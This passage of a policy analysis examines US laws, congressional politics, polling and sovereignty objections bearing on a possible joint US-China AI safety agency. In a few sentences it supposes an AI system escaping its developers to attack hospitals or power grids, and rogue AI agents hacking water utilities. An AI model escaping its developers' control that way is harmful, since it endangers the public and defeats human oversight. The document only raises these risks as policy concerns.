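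These measures would restrict what the United States could send to China, but they wouldn't stop it from joining an AI agency. An agency laboratory in Beijing couldn't have Blackwell-class chips while the ban lasted, and the president couldn't offer them in return for inspection rights. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that the House committee approved had no waiver for the most advanced chips. If the final text doesn't add one, Congress would have to pass another law to make an exception.

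The president would keep more freedom to license other advanced chips. To block a licence, Congress would have to pass a resolution within 30 days, and the president could veto it. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to use it, and none stopped a sale.

The Chip Security Act might even help a joint agency. It could require American companies to fit exported chips with location reporting that might replace some inspections. Beijing would probably dislike having American tracking devices in its data centres, but an agency could offer to share the data with both governments.

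The remote access rule could matter if the agency rented computing power abroad so that Chinese developers could test their models. A short test might be too small to count as "significant", but a permanent testing centre would probably count as significant and so need a licence.

### The science agreement

The United States and China have had a joint body for science, the Joint Commission, since they signed an executive agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979. The agreement created the commission to plan and coordinate the work, and encouraged contacts between government agencies, universities and other organisations. It named OSTP as the American coordinator, but in 2011 Congress forbade OSTP to work bilaterally with China.

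The two governments kept extending the agreement until it lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they renewed it for five years, backdated to August, but limited it to basic research between government bodies. They removed the language encouraging universities and companies to take part, and added terms on researchers' safety and equal access to data. The State Department said the new version would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI.

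These limits did not satisfy the agreement's critics in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, had urged the Biden administration to leave the decision to Trump, and he objected when it renewed the agreement five weeks before Trump took office. Some members had also backed a bill requiring advance notice to Congress of any renewal. But the critics couldn't stop the renewal because it didn't need a vote in Congress.

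The science agreement is therefore a poor legal basis for a joint AI agency. But it wouldn't prevent one, because it excludes AI only from work done under that agreement, and the two governments could sign a separate agreement. The Joint Commission is also a useful precedent because it shows that a president can set up a modest permanent body with China without asking Congress.

### Taiwan's place in a joint agency

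Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and opposes its membership in organisations of states. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency that tracked chips would need Taiwan's cooperation. If Beijing made Taiwan's exclusion a condition of founding the agency, Washington would have to consider two laws in particular.

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 says that nothing in it should serve as a basis for excluding Taiwan from "continued membership" in an international organisation. This stops officials from using the act to justify removing Taiwan from a body it already belongs to, but it doesn't give Taiwan a right to join a new one.

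The TAIPEI Act, which Trump signed in March 2020, says US policy should be to advocate Taiwan's membership, "as appropriate", in organisations that the United States belongs to and that don't require members to be states. In other suitable bodies, American representatives should seek observer status for Taiwan. They should also raise the matter with Beijing. Earlier laws wouldn't apply to a new AI agency, because they told the State Department to seek observer status for Taiwan only in specific bodies, such as the World Health Organization and Interpol.

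The words "should" and "as appropriate" give the president a lot of discretion. He could decide that pressing for Taiwan's membership was inappropriate if it would prevent an agreement on dangerous AI, and the act sets no penalty for this. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the president alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognises, so Congress would have trouble dictating his position on Taiwan's legal status. But senators could make Taiwan's participation a condition of their consent to a treaty, and Congress could make it a condition of paying US dues to the agency. Either condition might lead Beijing to refuse to join.

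Diplomats have found ways around this problem before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a customs territory in January 2002, a few weeks after China joined. The IAEA is a closer model. It excluded Taiwan's government in 1971, after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, but its inspectors kept visiting Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that involved the United States. An AI agency could similarly inspect Taiwan's chip factories without making Taiwan a member. It is unclear whether Taiwan's supporters in Congress would accept inspections without membership.

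The founders could also avoid the question by limiting membership to the United States and China, but the Wolf Amendment's ban on bilateral work would cover a two-country agency. OSTP and NASA would then have to certify their participation in the agency or stay out.

### Do these laws forbid a joint agency?

US laws that restrict cooperation with China do not prohibit co-founding an AI agency with it, although their broadest phrases might suggest otherwise when read alone. Each law limits certain officials or certain technology, and most let the executive branch make exceptions.

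| Law or agreement | What it could block | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Work by OSTP or NASA in a two-country agency | OSTP or NASA by certification, or Congress |
| Limits on military contacts | Exposing Chinese officers to sensitive US capabilities | The defence secretary judges the risk |
| Weapons laboratory rule | Visits by Chinese citizens to non-public areas | The energy secretary |
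| Export controls | Sharing chip designs and other controlled technology | The Commerce Department, by licence |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, if it becomes law | Blackwell-class chips for an agency laboratory in China | Probably only Congress |
| Science agreement | Using that agreement for joint work on AI | The two governments |
| TAIPEI Act | Nothing outright, but it favours a place for Taiwan | The president decides what is appropriate |

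The more the agency did, the more these laws would restrict it. Hardly any of them would apply to a hotline run by the Treasury. A shared laboratory where Chinese and American engineers examined the inner workings of frontier models could need several licences and waivers, and a hostile official could delay any of them.

Congress could also pass a real ban quite easily. Section 537 of the same 2026 law that contains the Wolf Amendment forbids using the law's funds to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, a UN agreement on weapons sales, until the Senate approves the treaty. A similar provision about an AI agency would keep the Commerce Department's model testers out of the agency's work, and Congress could add one to any year's spending law.

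## How far hostility to China in Congress reaches AI safety

Congress could pass a law to keep the United States out of a joint agency, but such a law is less certain than people often assume, even though hostility to China is one of the few things the two parties share. A senator can see China as a rival, vote to keep advanced chips from it and still want an agreement with it about dangerous AI. During the Cold War, Congress approved SALT I while the United States and its allies kept a long list of technology they would not sell to the Soviet Union.

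Almost every member of the current Congress treats China as a rival, and large majorities want to keep the best chips from it. Far fewer members have taken a position on AI safety agreements, and most of those who have are Democrats who support them.

### Votes and bills on China

In January 2023 the House voted 365–65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. All 65 opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats voted yes. In March 2024 the House voted 352–65 for a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with 50 Democrats and 15 Republicans voting no. A version became law the next month. Donald Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it, so even a lopsided vote against China doesn't always determine policy.

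Members also introduce many bills about China. Zhang (2025), in a *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* published by the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank, counted 564 bills in the current Congress that mentioned China by the summer of 2025. Of these, 247 had substantive provisions about the country. Zhang (2026), in a later *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, counted another 365 from August to December. That was about 7 per cent of everything members introduced in those months, up from between 4 and 5 per cent earlier in the year.

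These totals overstate the hostility somewhat because they include any bill that mentions China, even one about ejiao, a gelatin made from donkey hides. ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* counts only "significant" bills and finds 67 for the first half of 2026. Because this test is stricter, the lower number doesn't show that Congress lost interest. But ICAS does think that members, who used to set the agenda on China, now mostly react to the White House.

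Republicans sponsored 337 of the 365 bills from late 2025, and Democrats sponsored the other 28. Zhang partly attributes the gap to Republican control of both houses, which gives Republican bills a better chance. Interest in China is still broad, especially in the Senate. In the first half of 2025, 38 per cent of senators and 19 per cent of representatives were the lead sponsor of at least one China bill, according to *The Big Picture* by The Asia Group, a consultancy. The consultancy also counted 56 congressional hearings on China that year, 47 per cent more than in 2024.

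Some scholars think hostility to China is easing. In The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration*, Jessica Chen Weiss, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that the "so-called consensus on China has broken down" and that members of both parties increasingly want a less adversarial relationship. Two bipartisan delegations visited China in the nine months before June 2026. Adam Smith, the Democrat who led one of them, said afterwards that the two countries had to work out how to coexist. Few members have stopped calling China a rival, so the change is probably in how they want to handle it.

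### Keeping chips from China and Chinese models out

The votes on chips are even more one-sided than the vote on TikTok, though most have taken place in committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. It also approved a bill on tracking exported chips by 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In September, trade groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to leave the Senate's version out of the defence bill, but they have not succeeded so far.

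Members of both parties also pushed back after Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, introducing more than 20 bills to block Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, The Star reported. About two months earlier, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had proposed a resolution on restricting the chips needed for frontier AI, according to Roll Call.

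Some members also want to keep Chinese AI out of American products. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the select committee, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a joint investigation. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they studied how American companies build Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, into consumer products. They looked at where the models came from, whether Chinese developers had trained them on the output of American models without permission, and whether American companies had a good alternative to cheap Chinese models.

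Both chairmen are Republicans, and the announcement names no Democrat as a co-author. But Congress as a whole had already acted on the same worry in December 2025, when it passed an annual defence law that restricts the use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

This could cause trouble for a joint agency that set testing standards, even though none of it is about agreements between governments. If the agency certified a Chinese model as safe, members of Congress who want that model off the American market would accuse the agency of advertising for China.

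### The Democrats who want an agreement

In September 2026, Democrats in Congress made at least four appeals for international rules on AI, three of them in the two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the most radical bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it later that month, and it has not become law. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. US policy would be to seek international agreements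 that stop anyone from building such systems, and to use export controls for the same purpose. Sanders and Casar evidently think the US can deny a country technology and still make agreements with it.

Congress can't force a president to negotiate, so the international part of the bill would mostly state a goal. The domestic part might matter more for a joint agency, because it would create the federal AI regulator that the United States lacks and that an international body could work with.

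Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on a global framework for AI, as Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported on 14 September. Four days later Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, all senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent a letter specifically about China to the secretaries of state and the Treasury. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists 29 signers in all and four aims:

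- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety
- a permanent channel for emergencies and unusual events
- limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- talks between American and Chinese AI researchers.

The governments announced an incident channel about a week later. They agreed on no red lines.

On 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump, in a letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI and compared the task with US-Soviet nuclear arms talks, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*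 (2026). Somebody would have to do the verifying, so the senators were asking for something fairly close to a joint agency. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The midterm elections don't seem to have reduced this interest. Two days after them, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology, called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans want them hacking theirs. Walkinshaw hadn't signed the Meeks letter, so support among Democrats extends beyond its signatories.

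The signatures don't show a majority either. The 17 senators were a little over a third of the Democratic side of the Senate, and the 29 House signers were about a seventh of House Democrats. A member can miss a letter for ordinary reasons, such as a short deadline. But signing one is also easy, because it commits nobody to vote for money, inspectors or limits on companies in their own state.

Some of the signers will soon have more power, since Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Maria Cantwell, who signed the Senate letter, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. By custom they would become the chairs. Both committees would probably handle parts of a bill founding a joint agency. The House must decide whether to renew the select committee on China, because select committees expire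 with each Congress.

### Condemning Trump's deals while backing AI talks

Many of the same Democrats accuse Trump of being too soft on China. On the day the 17 senators released their letter, one of them, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, appeared with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer at a news conference attacking Trump's chip policy. Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race".

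Several senators have taken both positions in public.

| Member | On competition with China | On AI agreements or talks |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | Wants Congress to set AI export policy by law | Signed the letter of the 17 senators |
| Chris Van Hollen | Signed a letter against Trump's suspension of export controls | Led the letter of the 17 senators |
| Ben Ray Luján | Signed the same letter on export controls | Signed the letter of the 17 senators |
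| Chris Coons | Proposed resolutions with Republicans on chips and on the Chinese threat | Welcomed AI talks in May 2026 |
| Andy Kim | Co-sponsored a bill on chipmaking machines | Not opposed to talks, but wants details |

The export-control letter appears in *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Senator Chris Coons was especially quick to combine the two positions. *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026), from his office, reports that in early May 2026 he and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led 16 senators from both parties in a resolution about the growing threat from China. On 15 May, Coons and nine other Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee welcomed news of AI talks.

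In their statement, those ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed discussions on keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors. They condemned almost everything else about Trump's Beijing summit, including what they saw as his refusal to defend American support for Taiwan and what they called "minimal and reversible 'deals'". Their concern about the safety talks was what Trump might give away in return, and they warned that the talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender".

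This position is coherent because China's gain from a better chip is often America's loss, while both countries lose if an AI system escapes its developers and attacks hospitals or power grids. It also suits Democrats as the opposition party, because they can attack Trump for selling chips and for failing to get a safety agreement, and they don't have to say what they would offer Beijing for one.

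A formal agreement would probably also come before Congress. Members who don't trust Trump's personal bargains with Xi have a good reason to ask for an agreement they could read, amend and vote on.

### Republicans on the record

No Republican signed either September letter. James Lankford, a senator from Oklahoma, is the clearest exception to the party's silence. Asked about AI talks after the May summit, he told the news site Semafor that he supported the administration's approach and that the two countries needed to discuss the limits "just so there is some kind of international agreement". He was more supportive of talks than many Democrats have been, but he wasn't asked about an agency with its own powers.

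A few others show some openness to dealing with Beijing. Steve Daines of Montana has been the Senate Republicans' main contact with Chinese leaders, though mostly on trade. The Asia Group reports that Jim Risch, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, has introduced bills on AI diplomacy and other subjects. He is also a sponsor of the bill on chipmaking machines, so the AI diplomacy he supports may not be with China.

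Republicans in the administration have said more than those in Congress. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in May that the United States and China had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). He added that the United States also wanted to "maintain an advantage" and said the two goals were in tension. Outside government, an opinion piece published in the conservative Washington Examiner before Xi's visit, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged Trump to negotiate a strong international agreement to end the AI race.

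Some Republicans want to cut off cooperation altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. He aimed it at companies and researchers rather than diplomats, but a joint laboratory could hardly operate under such a law. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

From January, a law founding an agency would need votes from at least four Republican senators, and a treaty would need eleven. Lankford is the only Republican senator who has spoken clearly in favour of even a loose agreement. The others may be undecided or waiting to see what Trump wants, so their silence can't be counted as support, though it is better for supporters than open opposition.

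### Theft, cheating and one-sided restraint

Some Democrats accept the argument against a safety agreement with China in particular, which is based on Beijing's conduct. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who has worked on AI regulation for years, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Doubts about China's promises have a good precedent. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. AI companies are cautious too. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

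Supporters of talks reply that Washington can learn from them too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials expect talks to give valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is true, but Chinese officials would also learn about American weaknesses from the same meetings. The better answer is that the risk depends on what the agency does. Inspectors with long-term access to a data centre could do serious damage, but an incident report need not contain anything worth stealing.

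Opponents also argue that China could break an agreement without anyone noticing. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975 and then ran a large secret programme, which Western governments understood only after scientists defected. AI could be even harder to police, because someone can copy a model's files in minutes, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model.

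The biological weapons ban had no inspectors, however, and the 17 senators asked for verification because they did not want to rely on promises. The largest training runs also need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to detect than a small laboratory. This helps most in verifying a cap on very large training runs. It helps much less if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, or if the agreement covers how people use existing models.

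Opponents conclude that if both countries agreed to the same cap, it would bind the United States more tightly than China. American companies face employees who talk to journalists, shareholders who sue and courts that enforce the rules, while a Chinese company could exceed the cap with its government's secret approval. A country that believes it is ahead also gives up more by slowing down, and Bessent calls the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI.

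Many supporters of an agreement with China also want domestic limits, with or without one. According to IANS, the 17 senators wrote that talks with Beijing should not delay stronger safeguards at home, and Sanders and Casar would pause American development whatever China did. If the United States is going to restrain its own companies, an agreement would make that less one-sided by restraining Chinese companies too. This argument won't persuade opponents of domestic limits, who include many Republicans.

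**Chips for safety.** The last objection is that Beijing would use safety talks to get export controls lifted, and it has already tried this to some extent. According to an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls removed. The article still supports talks, but argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises.

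Supporters and opponents largely agree on this point. That makes talks easier to defend in Congress, but it also keeps the US from offering what China most wants.

The distrust is well founded, but it counts against some of the agency's functions much more than others. If Beijing failed to report an incident through a hotline, the United States would be no worse off than it is without a hotline. But the United States could lose its lead if it complied with a cap on training that Beijing secretly broke.

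### What voters think

American voters also distinguish between disliking China and refusing to deal with it. In April 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 23 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of China, The Star reported. That share was low, but it had risen six points in a year and was about twice the 2023 figure, with increases in both parties.

The share of Americans who want to broadly reduce trade with China has fallen from 57 per cent in 2021 to 34 per cent, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, though 59 per cent of Republicans still want to. The Council also found that Republicans and Democrats both support a trade deal with Beijing and restrictions on technology exports, roughly the combination that many Democratic senators favour.

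Few pollsters have asked directly about an AI agreement with China. The most relevant poll is by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco reports that 77 per cent of the Republican voters surveyed liked the idea of Trump himself negotiating AI rules with Beijing. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the exact question, and the group has an interest in the result. Naming Trump must also have raised support among Republicans. Even so, 77 per cent is high enough that a neutral pollster would probably find substantial support too.

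Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if that might let China take the lead, although Republicans were less keen on regulation than others. The question concerned American rules, so it doesn't measure support for an agreement with China, but the result suggests that warnings about losing the race persuade fewer voters than politicians may think. In Change Research's February survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70 per cent expected AI to change their lives somewhat or a great deal within five years. Of that group, 43 per cent expected the change to be negative and 25 per cent positive.

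Many voters think the United States has already lost the lead. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Only 17 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats chose the United States, and in both parties more people chose China. So if a senator argues that an agreement would throw away America's lead, many voters won't believe that America has one. Some of them might like an agreement that slowed China down, and others might fear it would keep the United States in second place.

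In a University of Maryland survey, 74 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent). But respondents heard arguments on both sides before answering, which few voters do, and the question wasn't about sharing control with Beijing.

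Senators cannot learn from these polls how voters would react to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Opponents would certainly describe a joint agency in those terms, and support for it would probably drop.

### If another president negotiates

Support for talks among Republican voters and their representatives may depend a lot on who is negotiating. The Asia Group expected Trump's approach to increasingly shape Republican positions on China as the 2026 elections approached. It also cites polling in which 70 per cent of Trump voters were dissatisfied with his administration's efforts to make the country strategically independent. Many Republicans therefore probably dislike parts of his China policy but tolerate them because he is their president.

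A Democratic president who proposed the same agreement would lose that protection. In 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter by Tom Cotton warning Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel the deal. No Republican senator supported the finished agreement. Cotton is now one of the main sponsors of the chip bills, and he could plausibly write a similar letter to Beijing.

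Democrats, by contrast, gain by calling Trump's deals weak but would have reason to defend similar deals made by a Democratic president. Some, perhaps including Blumenthal, would still oppose such deals because they distrust China rather than the president. Supporters of a joint agency would have a harder time under a hawkish Republican president than under Trump or a Democrat, because that president might not negotiate at all and few Republicans in Congress would press him to.

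The next two years are unusually favourable in one respect, because a Republican president is already holding talks with China and Democrats who have asked for more than talks will run Congress. But a joint agency would require Trump to want limits on AI that he has so far resisted, and Democrats to give him a large diplomatic success shortly before a presidential election.

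## Objections to any international AI regulator

The Trump White House and many free-market analysts don't want any international body to have authority over American AI. They would object even to an agency founded with Britain, Canada and Japan, which would raise no concerns about Chinese inspectors in the United States.

### What the Trump administration has said

At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely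 that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also called a fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress. He didn't mention China, whose vice foreign minister had just asked for the UN to play a central role and promoted a new global organisation for AI cooperation.

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. He said that AI governance "must be local" and warned other countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

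Trump spoke about AI regulation several times in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, and the next day reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said "we can put guardrails" but named none, and also said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify.

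Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he falsely calls a hoax. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he also said "we have to be careful" and that his administration would watch AI through the Justice Department. But the Justice Department enforces existing laws, and no federal law limits how powerful a model a company may build.

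Trump's speech was in effect the US response to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Xinhua reported that Guterres had called earlier that day for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging dangers.

The administration also declined to sign the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but China did not. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. So the White House's objection can't be only to binding rules.

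The administration seems happy to sign international declarations that promote or protect American AI, and wary of those that might restrain it. A week after the Paris Call, American officials signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had rejected a global framework while presenting a Declaration on AI Opportunity, and asked free-market countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" together (IANS, 2026, *US rejects global AI governance*).

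The White House has few allies in opposing international AI oversight. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States was alone in pushing back when countries discussed AI governance at the UN. By September 2026 even AI companies disagreed with the president. The day after Trump rejected such oversight in a speech, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the Security Council to ask for it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Even Xi Jinping's position contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*).

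### Loss of sovereignty

The argument from sovereignty goes roughly like this:

1. The people who make rules for Americans should answer to American voters.
2. An international regulator would make rules for American companies.
3. Its officials wouldn't answer to American voters.
4. So the United States shouldn't join one.

Most international bodies can't make rules for American companies, so the claim that an international AI regulator would do so is the weakest step in the objection. These bodies set standards that governments choose whether to apply, or they hold governments to their promises. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a similar point in reply to Kratsios's 2025 speech, saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an AI treaty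 could bind OpenAI, and voters can remove members of Congress.

A sceptic can fairly object that once the United States has joined, refusing a new standard would strain its relations with other members, so Congress may approve rules it would never have written. Every serious agreement creates this kind of pressure, including the trade and arms agreements that presidents of both parties have signed. A country that can never commit itself to anything is less free in one important way, because it can't get commitments from others in return.

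Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, gave another reply earlier in the Security Council meeting at which Kratsios spoke. He warned governments not to cede "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy". If a handful of firms decide by themselves how powerful AI becomes, American voters don't control that either. This is a good argument for regulation, but a sceptic could accept it and still conclude that Congress should regulate AI without an international agency.

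### The Bricker Amendment

These worries are much older than AI. They came closest to changing the Constitution in the early 1950s, when Senator John Bricker campaigned for his amendment.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) gave Bricker's supporters reason to worry. In the 1910s, federal judges had struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they thought it exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then signed a treaty about the birds with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld the new law, so a treaty could apparently give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

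The United Nations made this seem more urgent. In 1950 a California appeals court relied on the UN Charter in refusing to enforce a state law that barred Japanese immigrants from owning land. The state's highest court rejected that reasoning two years later but struck the law down on other grounds. Southern senators saw that courts might use human rights treaties in the same way against racial segregation, so the campaign for sovereignty was partly a defence of discrimination.

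About two-thirds of the Senate sponsored Bricker's proposal in 1953. The version that reached the floor had three main parts:

- A treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution would have no effect.
- A treaty would become domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty.
- Congress could regulate executive agreements.

Dwight Eisenhower opposed the Bricker Amendment because he thought it would cripple American diplomacy. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to calm senators by promising that the administration wouldn't join the UN's planned human rights covenants. In February 1954, Bricker's own text failed 42–50. A milder substitute by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, got 60 votes to 31, one short of two-thirds.

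The campaign failed to change the Constitution, but Bricker got much of what he wanted in practice. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of soldiers' wives, four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and lawyers now treat this as settled. The United States avoided major human rights treaties for decades and ratified the Genocide Convention only in 1988, forty years after signing it. When senators did approve such treaties, they usually declared that courts couldn't apply them without legislation, conditions that the legal scholar Louis Henkin attributed to Bricker's lasting influence.

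This history weakens the sovereignty argument against an AI agency, because the protections Bricker demanded against treaties now largely exist. His proposed limit on the laws Congress may pass to implement a treaty never took effect, but that matters little for AI, because training and selling models is commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty.

*Reid* also answers part of the best-known critique of AI treaties. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) worry that limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech, and ask what would happen if other countries pressed the United States to give up some First Amendment protections. Under *Reid*, the government cannot legally give them up, but it could still agree to rules that American courts would uphold and that Congress would not otherwise have chosen.

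### Loss of the American lead

McBride, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, care more about losing the technological lead. They wrote in January 2025, after Joe Biden's administration had signed a European-led convention on AI and human rights. Their argument has four premises:

1. The United States leads the world in AI.
2. That lead is very valuable for American security and prosperity.
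3. Binding limits would slow American developers.
4. Rivals would cheat or refuse to join, and so catch up.

They conclude that dialogue on AI safety is wise but that it would be foolish to accept binding limits.

The first two premises are widely shared, including by people who reach the opposite conclusion. When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he too warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a national security risk, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But a lead doesn't protect the United States if an American company loses control of a dangerous system. McBride and Thierer doubt that such risks are serious, and this is probably the main disagreement. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at even a few per cent will accept losing some of the lead to reduce it, while someone who thinks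 it very unlikely will believe that limits would give up some of the lead for almost no benefit.

The third premise needs qualifying, since an incident-reporting duty would hardly slow anyone. It holds for a cap on training.

For the fourth objection, McBride and Thierer give practical reasons as well as examples of bad faith. Nuclear weapons can be monitored because they need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training a frontier model is also expensive, but they expect the cost to fall quickly, and inspectors might need deep access to models, data and code that neither companies nor governments would grant. Bengio answered at the Security Council that researchers are working on software and hardware that would let countries verify each other's compliance. Such tools could help a lot, but a cap that depended on them would have to wait until they worked.

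McBride and Thierer also doubt that illiberal countries would take part, and point out that China refused to sign a nonbinding text on military AI. That doubt looks weaker now, because Beijing has since asked for a global AI organisation and agreed to talks with Washington. These steps do not show whether it would keep its promises.

The objection that regulation would erode the US lead over China is stronger if the agency excludes China. An agency of friendly democracies would slow the United States but not its main competitor, whereas a verified limit on both countries could preserve whatever lead the United States had when the limit began. Anyone who opposes AI regulation mainly to stay ahead of China should therefore prefer an enforceable agreement that includes Beijing to a binding one that doesn't.

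### Rules that go out of date

Critics of international regulation also argue that AI changes within months while international rules take years to write, so the rules would forbid harmless things and miss dangerous ones. Kratsios wants regulators to update existing rules for particular uses instead.

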